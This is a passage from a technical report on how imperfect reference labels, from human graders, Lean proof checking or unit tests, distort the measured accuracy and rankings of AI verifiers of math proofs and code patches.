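An apparent accuracy above the ceiling is a sign that the verifier shares the graders' mistakes. The labels in the example are wrong on 80 steps, but B disagrees with them on only 20, which gives it an apparent accuracy of 98%. B must therefore repeat at least 60 of the graders' mistakes, so its true accuracy is at most 94%. A, with an apparent accuracy of 92%, could still be perfect.

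This check requires an estimate of the labels' accuracy, which few benchmarks provide. On a small test set, a verifier can also exceed the ceiling by luck. A verifier that copies the graders' mistakes can still score at or below the ceiling. For example, one that repeated all 80 of their mistakes and added 80 of its own would score 92%, the same as A, although its true accuracy would be 84%.

The condition that graders be right more often than wrong can fail on hard material. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, new clinicians flagged only 44% of the flawed answers. Suppose a benchmark took its labels from individual graders with that recall, and their misses were independent of the verifier's. For every 100 additional real errors the verifier found, 44 would count as correct and 56 as false alarms, so its apparent accuracy would fall as it got better at finding errors.

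*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows both distortions, with a language model's answers as the reference instead of human labels. The researchers scored other models by whether their answers matched a judge model's, then compared those scores with the models' true accuracy. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, because it accepted wrong answers that it also gave. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself. If human graders have a similar effect, scores based on their labels will be too low for verifiers that are more accurate than the graders and too high for some that are not.

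### When rankings survive

Distorted scores do less harm if they still rank verifiers correctly. When mistakes are independent, recall minus the false-alarm rate ranks them correctly. With the graders in the running example, it comes out at 75% of its true value for every verifier. The verifier that is truly better on this measure therefore still scores higher, though by a smaller margin.

Accuracy can rank verifiers in the wrong order even if their mistakes are independent of the graders', because labels that miss many errors understate the value of finding more. Suppose one verifier catches 190 of the 200 errors and raises 24 false alarms, while another catches 160 and raises none. Their true accuracies are 96.6% and 96.0%, but their expected apparent accuracies are 89.2% and 89.6%. The first verifier finds 30 more errors. The graders marked about 24 of these and missed the other 6, so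 finding them raises its apparent score by a net 18 steps. Its 24 false alarms lower that score by about 22 steps, since the graders wrongly marked only one of the same steps on average.

In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) found in simulations that an imperfect reference can leave differences in sensitivity and specificity between two medical tests fairly accurate in realistic conditions. Comparisons that used odds ratios were more biased, even when mistakes were independent. They also reanalysed ten studies of two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. The tests' estimated false-alarm rates were 21.7% and 18.5% when the reference was treated as perfect, and 9.0% and 5.9% when the analysis allowed for its mistakes. The difference between the tests hardly changed, going from 3.2 to 3.1 percentage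 points.

Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. A and B differ in this way. Human labels may therefore be adequate for comparing two versions of a verifier that share a design and training data, since any advantage from sharing the labels' mistakes should be similar for both. They are much less safe for comparing a verifier trained on human labels with one trained by another method.

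Rankings can also be wrong because the tests being compared influence the labels. In *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009) modelled a trial of two screening tests in which only people who scored high on either test, or later developed symptoms, received a definitive examination. The trial recorded everyone else as healthy. The worse test led to an examination for 34% of the people with the disease, and the better test for 8%, so the worse test had found many of the recorded cases.

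The researchers compared the tests by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a person with the disease scores higher than a person without it. The true areas were 0.64 for the worse test and 0.70 for the better one, but in the trial they would have appeared to be 0.82 and 0.75. Even with 33,000 participants, 71% of simulated trials showed a significant difference, always in favour of the worse test. The order was generally correct when both tests led to examination at the same rate.

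A benchmark could go wrong in a similar way if its builders rechecked only the labels that one particular verifier had disputed. A simpler form of the problem arises when the method being tested directly helps set the reference. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this incorporation bias and explain that it inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Showing graders a model's assessment before they choose a label carries some of the same risk.

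### Why shared mistakes are likely

A verifier trained on human labels can learn the graders' mistakes, but it doesn't learn every kind equally. Suppose the graders in the running example missed 40 errors through lapses of attention, and caught 80% of the errors of each type. In a large training set labelled this way, most examples of each type would be marked "wrong". A process reward model that learned those frequencies would give incorrect steps of these types a low score, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag them all. It could then have better recall than the people who labelled its training data, as A does.

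Now suppose the graders caught every arithmetic slip but never noticed when a solution used a theorem without checking one of its conditions. Their overall recall could still be 80%, but every example of this error would be labeled "correct", and the model would learn to pass it. The graders' recall alone therefore doesn't show whether training on their labels is more likely to produce A or B. That depends on how consistently they miss the same kinds of errors.

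A verifier can also acquire human blind spots without training on graders' labels. Language models learn from textbooks, papers and worked solutions that people wrote, and the graders learned mathematics from much the same material. Errors that readers seldom notice are likely to stay uncorrected in these texts, so the model trains on flawed steps presented as ordinary reasoning. Models and graders may also too readily accept a fluent argument that ends in the right answer.

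A verifier can share mistakes with graders even if they had no common training, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 120 of the 200 errors are obvious and 80 are subtle. The graders and the verifier each catch all the obvious errors and, independently of each other, half of the subtle ones. Both have a recall of 80%. But of the 160 errors that the graders caught, the verifier finds 140, or 87.5%. The formulas for independent mistakes would predict 128.

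Direct evidence of shared mistakes comes mainly from comparisons between models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of automated judge. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and unstated grading conventions, but the study could not separate them. It counts any departure from the human raters' label as an error, so disagreement among the raters may explain part of the overlap. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking label quality, allows for this ambiguity. When judges agree with a label, it leaves open whether the label is right or the judges share a bias.

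These studies don't measure how often verifiers share mistakes with human graders. More careful grading would remove only some of those shared mistakes. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes the accuracy of a reference from its independence. If dentists label an X-ray by looking at the same image that the model sees, their labels are not independent evidence of disease, however skilled the dentists are. Similarly, when graders and verifiers judge a proof by reading the same text, a persuasively written step can mislead both.

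## Can a proof checker such as Lean supply the correct labels?

Persuasive writing has no effect on a proof checker, because the checker doesn't process prose. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Lean is therefore unlikely to make the same mistakes as people. However, it is difficult to use the result for a formal proof to label a prose proof.

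### What Lean checks

A Lean proof begins with some assumptions and a goal. Each command, called a tactic, changes the assumptions or the goal, for instance by adding a fact, rewriting the goal or splitting it into cases. The proof is finished when no goals remain. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, which proves that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t.

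| Step in words | Line of Lean |
|---|---|
| A square is never negative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0 | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1 | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| Therefore t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0 | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t² | `linarith [h1]` |

The first line cites `sq_nonneg`, a lemma from Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library. The tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities, `linarith` proves linear inequalities, and `rw` substitutes one expression for another.

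If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions. A rejection shows much less. Lean rejected three other proofs in the paper, each for a different reason. The first needed, for every bound N, a suitable number above N, but used 1, which is wrong. The second, about groups, stated without argument that conjugating by y leaves x unchanged, which left a gap whether or not the claim was true. The third was mathematically sound. It used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ to show that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n, but cited the library lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept.

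### How LeanPRM turns verdicts into step labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted step labels for prose proofs without paying graders. Their procedure has four stages.

1. A Claude model receives a theorem already stated in Lean and writes a whole proof in one pass. Each numbered step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the line of Lean that carries it out.
2. Lean compiles the proof. The model never sees the result, because it would then repair its mistakes or give up, and the researchers wanted the natural errors it makes while trying to succeed.
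3. If Lean rejects a line, a second model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean is at fault. It may patch a purely formal fault once. It discards proofs whose prose and Lean describe different mathematics.
4. If the proof compiles and the second model finds that the prose matches, every step gets the label "correct". If a mathematical failure remains, the steps before the first failing line get "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect".

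After filtering, this produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. Of these proofs, 4,264 contain an error. The researchers set aside 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs as a benchmark, LeanPRM-Bench. A verifier's score is the share of these 200 proofs in which it labels every step correctly.

The "incorrect" labels are not Lean's alone. They also depend on a language model's opinion about why Lean rejected a line.

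### An audit of the labels

To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs without seeing their labels and name the first wrong step, if there was one. It gave a usable answer for 99. Of these, it disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

If Opus 5 was right, the "correct" labels are very reliable, though a sample of 52 can't rule out an error rate of several percent. More than 40% of the "incorrect" labels were wrong. To find out where the wrong labels came from, the researchers showed Opus 5 the rejected step from 30 proofs in each of six error classes and asked whether the step was true and adequately justified.

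| Class assigned by the second model | Type | Steps that Opus 5 judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the wrong direction | Formal | 28 of 30 |
| Misapplied lemma | Formal | 26 of 30 |
| Other | Formal | 26 of 30 |
| Misused automation | Formal | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 |

The researchers then removed every proof whose first failure was in a formal class, which removed just over a third of the incorrect proofs. They kept the mathematical classes, although Opus 5 judged that 43% of the steps it saw from the two largest of these classes were sound. They think that in most of these cases the second model had mistaken a formal failure for a mathematical one.

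These figures allow a rough estimate of how many labels in LeanPRM-Bench are wrong. The two largest mathematical classes make up about half of the failures that survived the filter. If 43% of the labels in those two classes are wrong and all the others are right, about 22 of the benchmark's 100 "incorrect" proofs are mislabeled. If the other mathematical classes have the same error rate, about 43 are. A perfect verifier would then score between 78% and 89% on the full 200 proofs. Four commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%, so the benchmark may barely be able to distinguish a very good verifier from a perfect one. The estimate is loose because a sample of 30 is compatible with an error rate from about 27% to 61%, and it relies entirely on Opus 5.

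That reliance brings back the circularity that Lean was supposed to remove. Opus 5 is also one of the four commercial models, and it has the highest score. The researchers used its verdicts to help decide what the benchmark contains, and they replaced 30 of the original incorrect proofs after finding that their failures belonged to the formal classes. Opus 5 would probably have disagreed with the label on most of those proofs and lost the points. Other strong models might have disagreed with the same labels, so its advantage over them may be small. This is still a mild case of incorporation bias, and the researchers report no human check of the labels that could show how much it matters.

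### The proofs that four models mislabel

Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all disagreed with the Lean labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs in their original runs. Either the models make the same mistakes or some of the labels are wrong, and the paper reports no expert ruling. A small verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on Lean labels exactly matched the labels on 8 of the 26. This doesn't show that those 8 labels are correct, because a model trained on labels from the same procedure can learn its mistakes.

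One of those eight proofs appears in the paper in enough detail to check. The theorem is that any 1,985 distinct whole numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes up to 25, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents in its prime factorization, and the product of two numbers with the same pattern is a perfect square.

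Lean rejected step 5, which claims that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The researchers say the step does not justify this count, but its prose does contain an argument for it. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern, so we can set that pair aside and repeat the argument on the rest. Each round removes two numbers and adds one pair, which gives the stated count.

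Step 6 has a real gap. It replaces the pairs with the set of square roots of their products and assumes that this set has as many members as there are pairs. But two pairs can have the same root, since 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 missed the gap and accepted the whole proof, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6. Lean may have failed at step 5 because the Lean version of that step already describes the pairs by their roots. The prose proof seems to go wrong one step later than the label indicates, so Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were arguably right, though they lost the point.

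In another of the eight, a proof about quadratic functions introduces a name for a sum in step 19 and stops before reaching its conclusion. By convention, the label marks the last step as wrong. All four models accepted all 19 steps. The proof is certainly incomplete, so in this case an unqualified "correct" would be a mistake. However, the models' instructions did not mention the convention, and a model could notice that a proof is unfinished without finding fault with any one step. Too few of the 26 cases have been explained to count them all as blind spots or all as wrong labels.

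### Lean labels and human labels favour different verifiers

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, one on the Lean labels and the other on the human labels in PRM800K. They used the same method and number of updates for both. The benchmarks use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | Source of its labels | Untrained | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels |
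|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | Lean and a second model | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| ProcessBench | Human graders | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Hard2Verify | Human graders | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Human graders | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

Someone with only LeanPRM-Bench would choose the verifier trained on Lean labels, and someone with only ProcessBench would choose the other.

The researchers suspect that most of the ProcessBench gap comes from different rules about missing justification. Lean stops at the first line it can't derive. ProcessBench, as they read its instructions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. A verifier trained on Lean labels should therefore flag some solutions too early. In a longer training run, the verifier placed 158 flags before the step that ProcessBench's graders had marked, then 236, then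 379. The training data changed after the first count, so the rise could have another cause. Nobody has examined the early flags, and some may point to errors that the graders missed.

The Lean-trained verifier's results may also reflect its familiarity with proofs. It wins on LeanPRM, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, all of which contain proofs, whoever labelled them. PRM800K and ProcessBench instead contain fairly short solutions to problems with a final answer. The kind of text may therefore matter more than the source of the labels. Separating the two effects would require training another verifier on the same proofs with labels from a different source, which the researchers did not do.

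Each small verifier also seems to have learned patterns specific to its own training labels. The human-trained verifier scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on ProcessBench (83.0 to 79.8) but lower on Hard2Verify (63.1 to 85.5). The Lean-trained verifier nearly equals GPT-5.6 Sol on LeanPRM-Bench (74.7 to 75.3) but scores lower on IMO-GradingBench (66.4 to 83.2). A model with 4 billion parameters is unlikely to match a frontier model at finding errors in general, so each verifier has probably learned where one set of labels tends to place errors.

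Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are therefore the fairer tests, since neither small verifier was trained on labels made the same way as theirs. The Lean-trained verifier leads by more than 9 points on both. The human-trained verifier is far too lenient: it accepts about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, while graders gave full marks to only about 30%. These results are good evidence that Lean labels, even with some wrong ones among them, can teach a verifier something about proofs that human experts also recognise.

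### Does the formal statement mean the same thing?

A Lean verdict is relevant to a prose claim only if the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses the same claim. Lean can't check faithfulness because its input doesn't include the prose.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook exercise about proving that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A system translated this into Lean almost word for word, and the result compiled. But Lean's Mathlib library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix by convention. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the formal version without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false even though the original is true.

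Such failures are common. Zhang and colleagues had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The most successful of the original eight was an agent based on GPT-5.2, and 87.2% of its translations compiled, but two language models judged only 57.7% to be faithful. Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that had compiled but failed this test, and a majority confirmed 54 as real errors. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for statements from theoretical computer science. Between 97% and 99% of its system's translations compiled, but GPT-6.1 Sol judged between 57% and 62% to be faithful.

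Access to Lean's error messages helps less than the increase in compiled translations suggests. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected. A system that keeps editing a translation until it compiles may end up with a valid Lean statement that means something different from the original.

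In larger projects, the discrepancy can be far from the theorem. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI manuscript that claims a two-dimensional geometric object with certain properties exists. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean project is a single line that refers to a definition elsewhere, and none of the definitions behind it require the object to be two-dimensional. Lean therefore verified a weaker result, as OpenAI's notes acknowledge. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the project with access to every file, it focused on the proof and reported that the theorem matched the manuscript.

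A formal statement can be true for an uninteresting reason. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem about a sequence of random increments whose average, given the past, is zero. An early Lean version required each increment to be known one step too soon. A known increment with an average of zero must itself be zero, so the theorem applied only to processes that never move.

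### Who judges faithfulness?

Even with Lean, people or language models have to judge whether a formal statement is faithful to the prose. Lean can still save a lot of work on a whole theorem, because a reviewer who trusts it can skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions that give it meaning. In the OpenAI project, Shen and colleagues' software cut the number of declarations to read from 4,550 to 24. Lean saves less work on step labels, because every step has its own formal statement to compare with the prose.

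Human judgements of faithfulness are not very consistent. The three reviewers of the matrix translation gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On 69 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed 70% to 75% of the time, with a kappa of at most 0.27, so chance could explain most of that agreement.

Lean can occasionally correct human labels. If the original claim is true and Lean can prove that the formal version is false, the translation is unfaithful, however reasonable it looks. Zhang and colleagues report two translations that most reviewers accepted but that Lean confirmed were wrong. One left out the condition a ≤ b, without which the claim is false. The other required a group to have the same structure as an object whose structure no group can have.

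Models can do some of this work, but their labels need checking too. *LeanReviewBench* contains 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, with their informal counterparts and the relevant definitions. Of these, 110 are misaligned, meaning that the formal version differs in substance from the informal one. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, compared with 55.8% for always answering "misaligned". It caught 81% of the misaligned statements on which it gave a valid answer. A more structured prompt raised this to 93%, but also increased the share of its flags that were false alarms.

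GPT-6 Astra proposed the labels behind those scores, and a human annotator decided the cases it was unsure about. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both come from OpenAI, so GPT-6.1 Sol may get credit for mistakes that they share. A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly labeled one statement misaligned but dismissed the actual discrepancy because of a false algebraic claim. Astra reviewed 101 correct "misaligned" verdicts and found that 92 gave reasons consistent with the reference explanation.

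A judge can also fall behind the systems it judges. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it rejected 54 that had compiled. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections and found only 4 real translation errors. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and this review had missed about one in six errors in an earlier comparison with human labels. Even so, most of the rejections probably came from GPT-5.2's mistakes or from defective source statements.

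Precision falls as errors become rarer, so this can happen even if the judge gets no worse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of right ones. If a system gets 30% of its translations wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but if it gets 1% wrong, only 8% are.

### Wrong steps are harder to translate than right ones

These studies mostly concern translations of true statements. A verifier also has to deal with false ones, which turn out to be harder to translate faithfully. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and returns the result as ordinary feedback. Twenty-three students used it in a linear algebra course. Two researchers who knew the course assessed 1,159 steps, and its instructor settled their disagreements. They rated 1,038 steps correct,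 117 wrong and 4 too ambiguous to judge.

| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful translation | 18 | 22 |
| Faithful translation, step accepted | 980 | 1 |
| Faithful translation, step rejected | 40 | 94 |

The translations were unfaithful for 2% of correct steps and 19% of wrong ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip that left the dimensions mismatched, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix. The faithful translation would not compile in Lean, so the system kept revising it until it had silently corrected the student's mistake, and Lean then checked a step the student had not written.

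The system caught 94 of the 95 wrong steps that it translated faithfully, a recall of 99%. It passed the other one because it took the step for a restatement of a known fact and sent nothing to Lean. But the 99% figure overstates the system's performance, because it excludes the 22 wrong steps that the system translated unfaithfully. If the system accepted all 22, its recall over all 117 wrong steps would be 80%.

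Rejections were again less reliable than acceptances. Of the 134 faithfully translated steps that the system rejected, 40 were correct. Some used an unusual approach that the system's library of prepared lemmas did not cover. In others, the student had not stated matrix dimensions that any reader familiar with the course would have assumed.

### Treating a failed proof as no verdict

*LeanPRM* and *LeanSide* both turn some of Lean's failures into error labels. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and uses Lean's result on a step only under two conditions, locality and faithfulness. Locality means the formal statement covers the same inference as the step. If a proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c does not show that either step is valid.

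This condition matters because automated provers often prove a theorem differently from the original proof. Chen and colleagues describe how their system, when showing that a suitable constant exists, may choose A + B + 1 where the original proof used the larger of A and B, because that makes the rest of the proof easier. Either choice works, but a formal proof that departs from the original gives no grounds for labelling the original's steps as correct.

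To meet the two conditions, Wang and colleagues' system splits each proof into small inferences, translates the suspicious ones into Lean, and has a model score each translation for faithfulness. If Lean finds no proof in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive. The system can reject a step on formal grounds only by proving the claim false or verifying a counterexample.

The researchers tested it on 350 Olympiad-style problems. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the full system agreed with the experts' verdict, including the location of any error, on 81.4% of proofs. When GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly, it agreed on 72.3%. Relaxing the faithfulness requirement lowered the full system's score to 70.9%, slightly worse than using no Lean. Without the split into small inferences, the score was 60.9%. These scores measure agreement with experts, so they can show that formal evidence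 helps a verifier match people, but not that it helps a verifier surpass them.

The same caution could produce better reference labels. A benchmark could take its sound items from faithful proofs that Lean accepts and its flawed items only from claims that Lean refutes, leaving everything else unlabelled. Any flag on a sound item would then be a real false alarm, and any pass on a flawed item a real miss, regardless of the graders' quality. But such a benchmark would contain few gaps, because a step can be true and still lack a necessary argument, and Lean can't refute a true claim. Unjustified assumptions were the largest class of failure in LeanPRM, so the benchmark would exclude a common kind of error. Flawed items could also come from planting errors in proofs that Lean has accepted.

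### The case for expert labels

*QEDBENCH* relied on expert graders instead of formal proofs. It argues that Lean's guarantees take so much work that they limit the size of a dataset. This argument is weaker now that models can write the Lean code. LeanPRM has more than 10,000 labelled proofs and needed no human annotation, although many of the labels that were easy to produce are doubtful.

Expert graders can also apply the standard that mathematicians use. They may accept a step that any specialist would consider trivial, and can give partial credit to a proof with one slip. In complex analysis, the *QEDBENCH* graders seem to have accepted unstated steps in routine integrals where several model judges deducted marks. Lean requires every step, even a trivial one, to follow from facts and tactics that the proof supplies, so it may reject a proof merely because the author wrote for a human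 reader.

Experts, by contrast, can mark a valid proof wrong because its argument is unfamiliar. *QEDBENCH* acknowledges that it may have undercounted valid proofs that take a non-standard route. Lean accepts any valid derivation, however unusual, and this may matter more as models find proofs that people would not have thought of.

### Axioms, library coverage and the choice of proofs

What Lean accepts also depends on its axioms. Proofs based on Mathlib normally use three standard ones, and a Lean command lists the axioms any theorem depends on. But a user can declare new axioms, and if these contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything. The placeholder `sorry` makes Lean accept a claim without proof, though Lean gives a warning. The tactic `native_decide` relies on compiled code, so trusting its result means trusting more than the kernel.

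These shortcuts, including `admit`, a variant of `sorry`, occur in 605 of the proofs in LeanPRM. Many could be harmless, since a placeholder in a proof already labelled incorrect does not make a false claim look proved. A text search found only one proof labelled correct with an explicit placeholder, but the researchers did not check whether any cited lemmas depend on one. Chen and colleagues check more carefully, running each finished proof through an independent kernel and confirming that it still proves the original formal statement. These checks guard against a bug in one kernel and against changes to the theorem.

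Library coverage limits which subjects Lean can label. A claim is much easier to formalise if Mathlib already defines the objects it mentions. Wang and colleagues' system scored higher than GPT-5.4 in most university subjects, for example 100% against 87.5% on 40 linear algebra problems, but both scored 80% on 20 convex optimisation problems. The samples are small, and library coverage is only one possible explanation. Recent research is even harder to formalise. Of the 121 results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October 2026, 22 had no complete Lean verification, and Chen and colleagues' system needed more than a hundred auxiliary results to finish one of them.

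LeanPRM avoids most of this difficulty by starting from theorems that other people had already stated in Lean. About 98% of its proofs come from two collections, and the theorems are mainly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. The researchers began with about 17,800 statements and kept proofs for 10,634. Nobody knows how well a verifier would do on the remaining statements, and the same is true of the disputed solutions that ProcessBench discarded.

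The share of surviving proofs that are correct also depends heavily on their source. It is 94% in Lean-Workbook but only 25% in NuminaMath, the harder of the two collections. A verifier could therefore give the right overall verdict on about 85% of the corpus without checking anything, by calling every NuminaMath proof incorrect and every other proof correct. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect proofs within each source for training, so this rule would have helped their own verifiers little. LeanPRM-Bench also requires a label for every step, which makes guessing much less useful on flawed proofs. But a verifier that recognises an easy source can still get full marks on its correct proofs by marking every step correct.

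## Can unit tests supply the correct labels for code?

Researchers can run a program, so they can label it by what it does rather than by how convincing it looks to a reader. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Researchers usually label a program correct if it passes every test in a set, and wrong otherwise.

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from real software projects. An AI agent reads a report of a problem, called an issue, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The tests, which the agent never sees, come from the change the project's developers made to solve the problem. Some of the tests failed before that change and passed after it. The rest passed both before and after, and they catch patches that break something else.

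Lean's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections, but a failed unit test is more informative than a pass, because it gives a specific input on which the program didn't do what the test expects. A pass shows only that the program behaved as expected on the chosen inputs. Even a failure proves only a mismatch with the test, so a person or a model still has to judge whether the test fits the task.

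### A faulty function that passes

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example from a project in which programmers inserted bugs on purpose. The function `n_lists(n)` should return n separate empty lists. The correct version, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, makes a new list each time. The faulty version, `[[]] * n`, makes one list and refers to it n times.

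| Code run | Result with the correct version | Result with the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| `a = n_lists(3)` | `[[], [], []]` | `[[], [], []]` |
| `a[0].append(7)` | `[[7], [], []]` | `[[7], [7], [7]]` |

An obvious test checks that `n_lists(3)` equals `[[], [], []]`. The faulty version passes because Python compares the lists' contents and ignores whether the inner lists are the same object. If a benchmark has only this test, it labels the faulty version correct. The scoring then counts a correct bug report as a false alarm and rewards verifiers that miss the bug.

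Testing more values of n would not reveal the bug, since the two versions return equal results for every n. A test can reveal it only by changing one list and then checking the others.

### How wrong labels from tests affect a verifier's score

Tests can produce a wrong label in two ways.

| Mistake in the label | Typical cause | Effect on a verifier that judges the code correctly |
|---|---|---|
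| Wrong code labelled correct | The tests are too weak | Its flag counts as a false alarm, so its apparent false-alarm rate rises |
| Correct code labelled wrong | The tests require details that the task never stated | Its pass counts as a missed error, so its apparent recall falls |

As with human labels, a perfect verifier's apparent false-alarm rate is the share of passing programs that are really wrong.

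Wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out in a benchmark's totals. *CodeAssay* (2026) regraded 1,890 programs after an audit had corrected the tests, task descriptions and reference solutions. The new grades changed 170 labels (9%), 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The number of passing programs rose by only 4, so the overall pass rate barely changed despite the 170 wrong labels.

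### How often does wrong code pass?

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how often wrong code passes unit tests. They took HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 14% of the solutions that had passed were wrong. With the added tests, two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

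Later audits looked at patches for real projects. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for unfair tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they solved the issue. Running all the developers' tests rejected 7.8% of the passing patches. The researchers then had a language model try to write tests on which a passing patch behaves differently from the developers' own patch (the reference patch), and it succeeded for 29.6% of passing patches. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong.

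*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write stronger tests for the same benchmark and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, and the top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Tests from *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier method, rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of errors found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

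*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines each passing patch individually. A model lists what the task requires, looks for requirements that the patch may violate and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the patch fails it and a second model agrees that the task requires the tested behaviour.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. They counted a patch that passed the tests as wrong only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before.

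| Audit | Benchmark | Source of the patches | Passing patches found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Three agents | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 30 leading agents of 2025 | 19.8% of 11,041 |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% of 805 |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2% of 751 |
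| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | Several frontier models | 43.5% of 2,848 |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym | A model with 9 billion parameters | 26.1% of 1,854 |

If the audits are right, the last column is also the false-alarm rate that a perfect verifier would appear to have on those patches. The SWE-Gym figure could be much higher, because another 37.3% of the passing patches remained undetermined. The three results for SWE-bench Verified differ partly because the audits used different methods and partly because different agents wrote the patches, so the error rate of test labels is not a fixed property of a benchmark. DeepSWE has the highest rate in the table, even though engineers wrote its tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests.

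These audits are sometimes wrong too. Two of the researchers on the SWE-Gym audit checked 15 of the patches it had counted as wrong, without knowing the verdicts. One agreed with the audit on only 10 patches and the other on 12. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper procedure that reuses each new test on every other patch for the same task. Only 49% of the patches it rejected had also failed their individual audit. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to vague task descriptions, which leave room for disagreement about whether the patch or the description is at fault.

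### How often does correct code fail?

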